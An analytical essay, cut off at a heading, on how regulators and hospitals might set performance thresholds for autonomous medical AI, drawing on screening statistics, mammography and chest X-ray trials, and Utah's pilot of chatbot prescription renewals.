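The software falls eight percentage points short of specialists but finds 316 more cases than the district finds now. Replacing the specialists with it would still be a mistake, because it would miss 32 people whose disease they would have found. The result in the third row is better than the other two, so permission to use the software should not become a reason to withdraw a better service from people who already have it.

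Many Americans lack easy access to a doctor. Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors* cites estimates that 46% of US counties have no practising cardiologist and that about 71 million people live in areas short of primary care. It is a company's blog and favours AI care, but if the shortage is anywhere near this large, comparing AI with a doctor is unrealistic for many patients.

However, "better than nothing" is a dangerously low standard if regulators take it literally. A patient without a local doctor might still drive two hours to a hospital if her symptoms frightened her, and false reassurance from a chatbot could stop her. In the British trial of medical chatbots, people who used one chose no better course of action than a control group who used whatever they normally would. That control group is the right model for "today" because it shows what people do without the product.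 A positive result helps only if someone can treat the disease, so a district without specialists would gain much less than the table suggests.

CMS also has to decide which resources doctors should have when it measures current performance. Its roadmap cites the 2025 result for Microsoft's MAI-DxO, from a test in which the doctors could not look anything up. The software later easily outperformed generalists with reference materials too, but practicing doctors can also consult colleagues and, increasingly, AI.

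### What to measure

In an overall score, strong results on some tests can offset weaknesses that patients would not accept. Suppose a chatbot scores 98% on nine tests of competence and 60% on recognising emergencies. Its average is above 94%, but it should not decide who needs an ambulance. An agency can avoid this problem by requiring the software to reach a set minimum on each safety test.

The FDA's proposed tests also penalise excessive caution, which tests of sensitivity alone would reward. A system that sends everyone to the emergency department will never miss a heart attack, but it wastes money and exposes healthy people to needless procedures. A chatbot that refuses ordinary questions also fails its users.

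For a yes-or-no screening result, the agency needs sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the clinic will use. It also needs a rule for cases where the software gives no result. Overall accuracy is unsuitable because it gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan the same weight.

### How much worse is a missed case?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 2% of them have the disease.

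| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 85% | 92% | 30 | 784 | 91.9% |
| System | 92% | 88% | 16 | 1,176 | 88.1% |

The system misses 14 fewer cases but raises 392 more false alarms, or 28 for each extra case it finds. It is therefore preferable only if a miss is at least 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that ratio for a cancer that is curable only when doctors catch it early, but many would reject it for a slow condition whose follow-up test is a painful biopsy. The system's lower overall accuracy doesn't determine whether it is preferable.

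The break-even weight depends on how common the disease is:

break-even weight = (specificity lost ÷ sensitivity gained) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

In this example, where prevalence is 2%, the system is the better choice only if a miss is more than 4/7 × 98/2 = 28 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 10%, the threshold falls to about 5. If a clinic for high-risk patients (10% prevalence) and a general screening programme (2%) both judge a miss to be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should choose the system and the screening programme should keep the clinician. The choice changes at a prevalence of about 5.4%.

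Research can show how many people lose their sight after a missed diagnosis, or how long patients worry after a false alarm, but it can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. That is a judgment, and if the agency doesn't make it, the developer does by choosing the software's cut-off. A developer may prefer a cut-off that produces few misses, since a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit and a needless referral rarely does. The agency should publish the weight it gives a miss relative to a false alarm, with its reasons, and an official should have to defend it.

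The weight also depends on how many referred patients specialists can see. The clinician in the example refers 954 people and the system 1,360. If local specialists can see only 1,000, the extra referrals will delay treatment for people who are ill, and each false alarm will do more harm than it would where specialists have time to spare.

Adjusting the system's cut-off can sometimes make the judgment easier. The developer could raise it until the system's specificity matches the clinician's 92%. If the system still finds more cases than the clinician's 85%, it is better however much weight anyone gives to a miss. If it finds fewer, the choice depends on that weight.

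### How large a shortfall to accept

A trial can test for superiority or for non-inferiority. In a superiority trial, researchers try to show that the system is better than the comparator by more than chance would easily explain. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to rule out that it is worse by more than the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall the designers agree in advance to tolerate. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish non-inferiority, because a trial with very few patients would rarely find one even if the system were worse.

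Suppose 757 people with a disease go to clinicians, who find 681 cases (90.0%), and another 757 go to the system, which finds 675 (89.2%). The system's detection rate is 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) from about 3.9 points worse to 2.3 points better. The system is non-inferior if the margin is five points, because even a 3.9-point deficit is within it, but fails the test if the margin is two points. The result doesn't show superiority in either case.

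The size of the margin is another value judgment. If a country screens a million people and 2% have the disease, a shortfall of five percentage points in sensitivity means 1,000 more missed cases, and a shortfall of two points means 400. A faster or more widely available service might justify the additional misses. If the only benefit is a lower price, the savings may go to people other than the patients whose disease is missed.

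Repeated non-inferiority trials can also lower standards gradually if each new system is compared only with the previous one. Suppose clinicians find 90% of cases and a trial allows a system to find up to five points fewer. The first system passes at 86%, and the next only has to come within five points of that. If each system loses four points, the third finds 78% and could be on sale although every trial succeeded. The agency can prevent this by always comparing new systems with the original clinicians, or with the best care now available if that is better.

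### How many patients a trial needs

For two separate groups of patients, researchers can estimate the number of diseased people they need in each group with this formula:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [s(1 − s) + c(1 − c)] ÷ m²

Here *s* is the system's expected sensitivity, *c* is the clinicians' and *m* is the margin. With the figure 1.96, a system that falls short of the clinicians by the full margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The figure 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, meaning that a system as good as the clinicians has a 90% chance of passing. If the system and the clinicians both have a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is five points, the trial needs about 757 people with the disease per group. At 2% prevalence, researchers would have to screen about 38,000 people per group. With a two-point margin, they would need about 4,730 people with the disease and would have to screen about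 236,000 people per group.

A trial can be much smaller if the system is clearly better than the clinicians. If the system's true sensitivity is 95% and the clinicians' is 90%, about 145 diseased people per group are enough to test a five-point margin. Strict margins therefore raise trial costs most for developers whose products are barely good enough, which seems fair.

Researchers can also have the software and the clinicians read the same patients' images, so that only their disagreements affect the comparison. If the two disagree on 10% of diseased patients, and each is right in half of those cases, about 420 diseased people in total are enough for a five-point margin. This design measures how well each reads an image but can't show which one keeps patients healthier, because each patient receives only one course of care. Recruiting people at high risk also reduces the number of people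 to screen. But their disease may be more advanced and easier to see, so the software may look better than it would in ordinary use.

These formulas suit a yes-or-no result better than a conversation. Innolitics reports that the FDA concedes its proposed comparisons may lack the usual statistical power for open-ended outputs and asks how to set sample sizes for them. Lenz identifies an earlier gap, which is that the paper gives developers no method for turning a product's requirements into a passing score when its outputs vary and the product keeps changing.

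The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale. In the example above, it might authorise the system after a trial a quarter of the size, with 189 diseased people per group. That trial would measure the difference in sensitivity to within about six points instead of three, and data from ordinary use would have to make the estimate more precise.

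Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a trial before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also says openly that the change would save money and time for developers, who are its clients. The argument is good for errors that come to light by themselves, but weaker for screening, where counting missed cases still requires re-examining patients whom the software cleared. Monitoring then postpones much of the expense and leaves patients exposed to the uncertainty in the meantime. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to make it.

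### A standard for every group

An agency that wants the standard to hold for every group of patients needs far larger trials. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the people screened. To find 757 people from that minority who have the disease, at 2% prevalence, researchers would have to screen about 380,000 people in each trial arm, unless they recruited the minority separately.

Requiring a pass in every group also rejects some good systems by chance. If a system is exactly as good as clinicians in ten separate groups, and the trial has 90% power in each, the system will pass all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). An agency could test fewer groups, but it would learn less about who is at risk. A more sensible design would have a strict margin for everyone together, a wider one for each group, and extra recruitment where there is a specific reason to expect failure. For retinal software, that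 might be a type of camera or cloudy lenses in older eyes. For a chatbot, the FDA's list includes dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

The agency must also decide whether software has to perform equally well across groups or do at least as well as each group's present care. Suppose software finds 90% of cases in cities and 80% in rural areas, where present care finds 60%. Requiring equal sensitivity would block the software and leave rural patients with care that finds 60% of cases. The second requirement would give them access to the software. It seems the better condition for authorisation, although the agency should still press the developer to explain and reduce the gap between groups.

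When evidence for a group is missing, the agency can leave that group out of the authorisation. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes, so it didn't have to assume that the system would perform the same on children's retinas.

### The threshold for IDx-DR

In the IDx-DR trial, for example, Abràmoff and colleagues set thresholds in advance of more than 85% for sensitivity and more than 82.5% for specificity. The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, after they corrected for having deliberately recruited high-risk patients. They called the thresholds "superiority endpoints", but the software only had to exceed fixed numbers. The trial did not compare the software with doctors, so it could not show that the software was better than them.

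The specificity result was clear, because the whole confidence interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, was above the threshold. The best estimate of sensitivity also passed, but its interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the data were compatible with a true sensitivity of 83%, below the 85% threshold. With the same estimate, the trial would have needed roughly 890 people with the disease, instead of the 198 it had, to put the whole interval above 85%.

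The software couldn't read the photographs of 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. If those 10 count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%, below the threshold. If the clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, sensitivity for the whole procedure rises to 88%, but specificity falls to 86% because 23 of them are healthy. Whether the software passes also depends on what the clinic does when a photograph is unreadable, so the agency should test the clinic's procedure along with the software.

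The manufacturer now sells the test as LumineticsCore and has reported installing it in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This supports the main argument for putting the test in ordinary clinics, that patients will actually get tested. But adoption and attendance don't show how many cases the software misses in routine use, or whether fewer patients go blind.

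Researchers can measure missed cases on a large scale. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also cites a study in which EyeArt, a rival system, detected 95.7% of retinopathy that warranted referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. This figure is much more informative than a count of clinics, but it isn't directly comparable with the sensitivity in the IDx-DR trial, because the patients and the definition of disease were different.

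The company has also developed a version for a cheaper, handheld camera. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the camera takes one image of each eye instead of two, and its images have less contrast and show less of the retina. The company funded a study at eight primary care sites in 2023, and the researchers registered the endpoints publicly and received advice on them from the FDA. A cheaper camera could bring screening to more clinics even if it found slightly fewer cases per person screened, so it is a good test of how high the threshold should be.

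### As good as clinicians, or better?

The argument for parity is that software can be useful without being more accurate than clinicians. It may be cheaper, work at night or give the result before the patient leaves. If it offers any of these benefits and causes no more harm than clinicians, requiring greater accuracy deprives patients of the benefits without making them safer.

The agency has good reasons to require software to outperform clinicians in a trial. Software often does worse in use than in trials, one model can repeat its mistake across a whole country, and a health service that dismisses its clinicians can't quickly get them back. The agency should try to quantify each of these risks. For instance, if similar products have lost about four percentage points of sensitivity after installation, a new one should beat clinicians by at least four points in the trial, just to match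 them in practice. A trial in ordinary clinics would justify a smaller margin, because its results would already include part of that loss. The agency would have no comparable justification for requiring better performance merely because the decision-maker is a machine.

The standard could also rise every year if "today" in CMS's phrase includes the best software already in use, because each new system would have to beat that software. Makers of many American devices have the opposite incentive, because they can get clearance by showing substantial equivalence to a product already on the market. A 2018 test could remain the benchmark long after better ones appeared. If independent studies confirm the higher sensitivity that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues reported for a newer retinal system, 85% sensitivity will look too low to clinics that can choose between the two systems.

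But a rising standard can hurt people who can't get the best product. If the handheld camera found 84% of cases and a clinic could afford nothing else, banning it would lower that share to whatever the clinic finds without it. The standard should rise where patients can get the better alternative. Elsewhere, a product should only have to match the care patients now receive, provided the agency reconsiders when that care improves.

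The threshold for a system that acts alone should probably depend on its use. For a screening test that leaves existing specialists in place, it is reasonable to require that the system match people, after allowing for the drop in performance between trial and clinic. Before software replaces people whose skill would be hard to restore, an agency should require it to be clearly better than they are, especially if patients wouldn't soon discover its mistakes.

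### How developers could game the test

A company can pass a fixed test by trying repeatedly. Suppose a system's true sensitivity is 83%, the threshold is 85%, and each trial includes 198 people with the disease. The system will pass by luck about 22% of the time. If the company tries five equally good versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 85% would cut that chance to about 2%, though honest developers would need larger trials too. Companies should also have to register every trial before it starts, so that the agency can see the failures.

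The questions in public tests of language models may already be in a model's training data. The FDA names this problem and two others: tests can become saturated, with most products scoring too high to tell apart, and the cases may not represent real patients. An independent body could keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. That would be expensive, because experts would have to prepare new cases and establish the right answers, but a shared test would let regulators compare products.

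Companies can also make the test easier to pass by recruiting tired or inexperienced doctors for comparison, excluding patients with several illnesses, or picking graders who like the style of their model's answers. Under the FDA's ideas, developers would fix the scope of testing, scoring rules, expert graders and passing criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). This would prevent a company from changing the rules after seeing the results, but the company could still write generous rules at the start. The agency should therefore approve the choice of comparison doctors and patients before the trial begins.

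The FDA would also require graders, including any language models, to be independent of both the company selling the product and the developer of the underlying model. A language-model grader could mark thousands of answers cheaply, but a company could train its product to write whatever that grader rewards. Having doctors mark a random sample of the same answers would show whether rising scores reflected medically better answers.

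## Letting the system decide some cases and refer the rest

An agency that sets one threshold for a whole task will reject software that reads most images well and a few badly. A hospital could still use such software safely if it knew in advance which images the software would read badly. The software would decide the cases it almost never gets wrong and refer the rest to a radiologist, which engineers call *deferral*. On Liu and Liu's scale, the software would then work at A3 for some patients and at A1 or A2 for others.

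### From a score to a closed case

The software gives each case a score. The hospital or the manufacturer chooses a cautious cut-off, below which disease is very rare. The software closes every case below the cut-off, for example by issuing a normal report, and sends the rest to a person, along with any image it can't score.

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows what different cut-offs would do. Software called Transpara scored mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports what radiologists found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The software failed to score the mammograms of 306 of these women.

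| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

If the software had closed every case with a score of 7 or less, radiologists would have had 76% fewer examinations to read, and the programme would have missed six of the 244 cancers. If it had closed every case with a score of 9 or less, they would have had 92% fewer to read, but the programme would have missed 36 cancers. The number of missed cancers could be higher in both cases, because the table leaves out cancers that the radiologists overlooked.

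### When a confident system is wrong

Transpara's developers set its scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. The score therefore only ranks women by risk, and a 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of cancer. To choose a cut-off, someone has to measure how often women with each score turn out to have cancer.

Other systems state a probability, which is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the outcome occurs. If software gives each of 4,000 images a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing serious disease, about four of them should show it. If 20 do, the software is overconfident, and a hospital that closed those cases has missed 16 more patients than it expected.

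Software can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about some patients. Suppose 3,600 of the 4,000 images come from a new camera and 400 from an old one, and each group includes two patients with serious disease. The total of four matches the software's prediction, but the risk is 1 in 1,800 with the new camera and 1 in 200 with the old one, which is five times the predicted 1 in 1,000.

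Deferral protects patients only from errors the software makes with low confidence. If it gives a cancer a score of 8, a radiologist will see the image, but if it gives the cancer a 2, the woman gets a normal result, and lowering the cut-off from 7 to 5 won't help her. A hospital needs to know how many serious errors have very low scores, and it can learn this only by examining cases that the software would close.

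### Sending each case to whoever reads it better

A cut-off based on the software's confidence takes no account of what the doctor is good at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software reads 80% of blurred images correctly and radiologists read 75%, while for rib fractures the software gets 90% right and radiologists 98%. The software is less confident about the blurred images, so a confidence cut-off would send those to the radiologists and leave the fractures to the software. With 1,000 images of each kind, that gives 1,650 correct readings, while the opposite arrangement gives 1,780.

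In *learning to defer*, engineers train a second model, here called the router, to decide whether the software or the doctor should handle each case. They train it on past cases for which they know the right answer, the software's answer and the doctor's answer. The router learns to choose the option with the lower expected penalty, counting both errors and the doctor's time.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes itself as the first test of this on real medical images with real doctors' readings. It used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. A router that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist achieved 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. When the router could also send a case to a radiologist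 along with the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the AI still decided about 62% of cases alone.

That is a large improvement, but 324 images is a small sample. No radiologist had read all of them, so Sun and colleagues pooled up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, and the router could not learn any real doctor's strengths. The simple router also beat the AI and the doctors on two larger collections, but there the researchers had simulated the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings. A router given only the disease in question, with no information about the patient's image, did just as well at 97.5%. It had apparently learned which diseases to send to whom, so in this experiment the useful division was between tasks rather than between individual cases.

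A router also relies on how doctors performed when engineers trained it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is about experts whose performance changes, as it might when they are tired or out of practice.

### What the saved hours have to achieve

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital takes 10,000 chest images and its software reports 4,000 as normal without a radiologist reading them. The software misses eight significant findings among the 4,000, where radiologists would have missed five. At two minutes an image, the radiologists save about 133 hours.

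If all significant findings matter equally, the radiologists must use that time to make at least three extra findings among the other 6,000 images, or one for every 44 hours. Spread evenly, the time adds 80 seconds per image. If radiologists normally miss 60 significant findings in those images, they would have to catch one in 20 of them. That seems achievable, but a radiologist who looks at an image for longer doesn't necessarily see more. If the hospital cuts their hours instead, there will be no extra findings.

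The saving may also be smaller, because normal images are probably quicker to read. At one minute each, the hospital would save only 67 hours. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) analysed more than 438,000 readings of mammograms in Norway in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, and found a median time of 25 seconds and a mean of 41. Chest images may take longer, but two minutes is probably an overestimate for a normal one.

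The three additional misses harm patients whose images the software closed, while the extra findings help other patients. Nobody knows before the X-ray which group a patient will be in, so she could reasonably accept a 3 in 10,000 chance of an additional miss in return for a better chance that a radiologist finds whatever she has. This argument fails if the misses mostly affect one kind of patient, such as young people with early disease, who would bear most of the risk and get little of the benefit. It also fails if the hospital spends the saved hours on a different kind of scan. That might still be a good use of the time, but the hospital could no longer tell the chest patients that the exchange is in their interest.

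The hospital would also struggle to show that the figures are eight and five. If the software and the radiologists each handled a separate set of images, researchers would need roughly 60,000 closed cases in each set to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

### Sweden: one radiologist instead of two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, AI software that scores each examination and marks suspicious areas for radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The trial therefore tested whether one radiologist could replace two for lower-scoring examinations. It did not test whether software could replace both, because radiologists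 still read every examination.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 338 cancers in the group screened with AI and 262 in the group screened without it. The number of false alarms was almost the same (772 and 765), and radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had agreed to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval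 was 18% more, so AI-supported screening was narrowly non-inferior. The confidence interval also included 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this increase may overstate the benefit. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some of the women never needed. Later screening rounds should help show which is more common. Many Swedish regions have already begun using the method.

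Radiologists in the trial called back 114 women with scores up to 9 because the women had reported symptoms, such as a lump. Software that analyses only the image would close some of these cases, so a programme needs another way to act on reported symptoms.

### Spain: no radiologist for two thirds of women

A trial in Córdoba came closer to removing the radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, the AI software Transpara labelled examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The software alone settled 19,917 examinations, but every woman also had the standard double reading, so none of them depended on the software's decision.

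The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard one 198. Fifty-four cancers were found only with the AI strategy and 24 only with the standard one. The software had labelled 11 of those 24 as normal. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, because radiologists working with the software missed the other 13 of the 24.

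Even a result of 24 to 54 doesn't show that letting the system close cases helped. The additional cancers came from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. If the clinic had kept that support and also had radiologists read the low-risk examinations, it might have found up to 11 more cancers. The benefit to weigh against those cancers is the time saved by closing the low-risk examinations.

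False alarms would take up some of the time saved. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the trial report, reports that the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, rose by 14.8% and failed the non-inferiority test. That is about 220 more women. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recall. Based on that figure and their mean reading time, the strategy would save about 450 hours of reading, but the additional recalls would take about 220 hours.

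ScreenPoint says neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers using Transpara to rule out cancer without a radiologist. Hovda and colleagues understand the EU's AI Act to require human oversight of such decisions, but think the eventual definition of oversight might allow software alone to read low-risk mammograms.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some European clinics can already buy software that does this. ChestLink, which the Lithuanian company Oxipit developed, identifies normal chest X-rays in adults and signs the reports without a radiologist, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Sectra, which now owns Oxipit, recommends it for hospitals that have already used a semi-autonomous version. ChestLink has European certification for autonomous analysis (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*), and a clinic in Kaunas uses it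 for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers (AuntMinnieEurope, *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*).

ChestLink is cautious, so it closes only a minority of normal images. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British study in which the software cleared 9,821 of the 37,048 images that clinicians had judged normal. It also called normal 426 images on which clinicians had reported abnormalities, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant. That is about one for every 650 images cleared, compared with one in 500 in the invented example. But the study treated the clinicians' reports as correct, so it can't show how many significant findings the clinicians had missed.

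A Danish study had specialist chest radiologists re-read images from 1,529 patients, of whom 1,100 had abnormal images and 429 had normal ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives the AI software ChestLink's sensitivity for abnormal images as 99.1%, far above that of the original reports. At that sensitivity, the software would have cleared about ten of the abnormal images along with 120 of the normal ones. Roughly one in 13 of its normal reports would therefore have been wrong, although some of the missed abnormalities may have been minor.

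The same software would be much safer where most people are healthy. If 10% of 10,000 patients had abnormal images, it would clear about 2,520 normal images and nine abnormal ones, or one error in about 280 cleared images. Check-ups for healthy employees are therefore a better place to start than a hospital ward. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the Danish researchers also saw the most promise among outpatients. They suggested larger studies in which radiologists still review the images the software reports on.

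### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of skin lesions from patients urgently referred by their doctors for suspected cancer. If it classifies a lesion as harmless, the clinic can discharge the patient without involving a dermatologist. The company says in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that its European certificate allows the software to make these decisions without oversight.

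Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, has been more guarded. In May 2025, it conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence that it works and is worth the cost, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Pharmaphorum's *Skin Analytics' dermatology AI backed for NHS use* reports that NICE thought automated use could correctly identify more harmless lesions without a biopsy than dermatologists do, whether in person or from photographs.

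Philpott (2024) describes an NHS report on more than 33,500 patients in which 99.8% of DERM's negative results were right, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. About two in every 1,000 people whom the software cleared had cancer, compared with 11 in every 1,000 whom dermatologists cleared. These figures don't prove that DERM is better, because they depend on how common cancer is in each group, and dermatologists may have seen the more suspicious lesions. Skin Analytics' *Helping more people survive skin cancer* claims over 250,000 assessments at more than 40 NHS organisations, but we can't tell from that total how many patients were sent home based on the software's decision alone.

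Patients can often see a missed skin cancer, unlike a missed lung tumour. If the clinic tells a patient to come back when a mole grows or bleeds, she has some chance of catching the mistake herself.

### Acting on clear positives, or when nobody is available

A hospital could instead let software act only when it rates disease as very likely. A false alarm would then usually lead to a specialist, who could correct it. MASAI gives some idea of how common false alarms might be. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the software flagged 490 as extra high risk. Radiologists called back 189 of them, and 136 had cancer.

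If the software had recalled all 490, at least 28% would have had cancer, slightly more than the 25% among women recalled without AI. But 301 more women would have had to return for tests, increasing recalls in the AI group by about a third. Hernström and colleagues concluded that radiologists should keep the final decision to recall. Automatic recall would also save them little work, since only 1.2% of examinations were flagged. Letting software act alone makes more sense where speed matters, provided that it only orders a test or calls a doctor. If it started treatment, a specialist might come too late to correct an error.

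The argument for letting software act is different where no clinician is available. Suppose a small hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a year at night, when it has no radiologist, and 20 of them show something that needs treatment before morning. If the software finds 17, those patients get help sooner. The other three are worse off only if the staff send them home because the software found nothing. The hospital could act on positive results at once and treat negative ones as provisional until a radiologist reads them in the morning.

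However, deferral requires someone to take the difficult cases. If a hospital has no radiologist on site at night, software with a cautious cut-off would settle the easy cases, but the hospital would still need a radiologist on the phone or an ambulance to a larger hospital for the rest. Sun and colleagues suggest using their third option when the clinician on duty has the wrong speciality. The router could then give her the AI's output in the cases where it is likely to help.

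### The radiologist who never sees a normal image

When software decides the easy cases, disease is more common among the cases left for people to read. In the Spanish trial, the two strategies together found cancer in 8 of every 1,000 women, but the rate was 21 in every 1,000 among women whose images radiologists would still have read under the AI strategy. Readers tend to report disease more often when they expect it to be more common, and Lång and colleagues designed MASAI partly to exploit this effect. It might explain some of the additional recalls in Spain, although the software's marks could also be responsible.

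A longer-term risk is deskilling: radiologists may forget how varied healthy people look, and trainees may never learn. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) examines how learning to defer can shift bias from the algorithm to the human. To keep radiologists in practice, a hospital could mix some of the closed images back into their work. In the earlier example, returning 500 of the 4,000 images would take about 17 of the 133 hours.

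The returned images would also provide a weak check on the software. With eight missed findings in 4,000 closed images, a random sample of 500 would include one on average, and there is a 34% chance that it would include none. Closing a case is a final decision, and the patient has no reason to question a normal report. Her next doctor may rely on it and look less carefully. The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because they followed every woman for two years and had a cancer registry. A hospital that closes chest X-rays could do the same for lung cancer, but it would have no registry in which to find a missed pneumonia that another hospital treated a week later.

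## Granting authority in stages, monitoring it and withdrawing it

A hospital can't be certain in advance that software will be right when it decides cases alone, so it can start by giving the software no authority, add some as evidence accumulates, and take it back if the results get worse, much as hospitals already do with junior doctors.

### Four stages

| Stage | What happens to the system's output | What the hospital can learn |
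|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody treating the patient sees it | Whether the data arrive and how often the system is right |
| Supervised action | It takes effect once a clinician approves it | How patients and staff use the system |
| Action with sampled review | It takes effect at once, and clinicians check some cases afterwards | What happens when nobody corrects the system first |
| Action alone within a stated scope | It takes effect at once for listed tasks and patients, with only a small random audit | Rare errors and changes over time |

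Supervised action corresponds to A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. The system crosses the delegation boundary when its output takes effect before anyone has checked it.

Automation bias can make the results of supervised action look better than they are, so in some cases the clinician should record her own decision before seeing the AI's.

The hospital should also decide before launch what will send the system back a stage. Reasonable triggers include:

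- a serious error that could happen again;
- an alarm from the audit;
- a new version of the model, a new camera or a new group of patients;
- the loss of data that the system relied on, such as laboratory results;
- a sudden fall in the share of cases the system refers, which may mean that it has become overconfident.

Giving an AI system more authority should require evidence, but returning it to supervision should require only a reasonable suspicion of a problem. Unnecessary supervision takes up doctors' time and may delay care, while leaving a faulty system unsupervised can injure patients.

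### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying a version of this with repeat prescriptions. Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, signed an agreement with the state in October 2025 and launched the service in January (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

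Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a renewal. For this pilot, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice, or parts of its telehealth rules, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The AI office needed the division's consent to grant this waiver, because the agency that regulates an industry must agree, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Injured patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year. Either the office or the company can end it at any time for any reason.

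The division also promises not to discipline a clinician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software decided. Once the software acts alone, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a clinician who never saw the case.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, most of them common long-term treatments such as statins, antidepressants and contraceptives, but they also include blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The software must refer a request to a doctor if the pharmacy database shows a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, the case falls outside guidelines or the patient's condition suggests that the drug is causing harm. Medical Economics (2026) also lists possible drug interactions as a reason for referral. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

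Doctors' oversight decreases in three phases. A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes out immediately and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Dinsmore reports that the 250-patient limit applies to each drug class, but the signed agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system". With nine classes on the drug list, Dinsmore's version would require 2,250 reviews before the software could act alone.

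The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no pass mark. The state has to judge whether the results are good enough.

### What 250 clean cases can show

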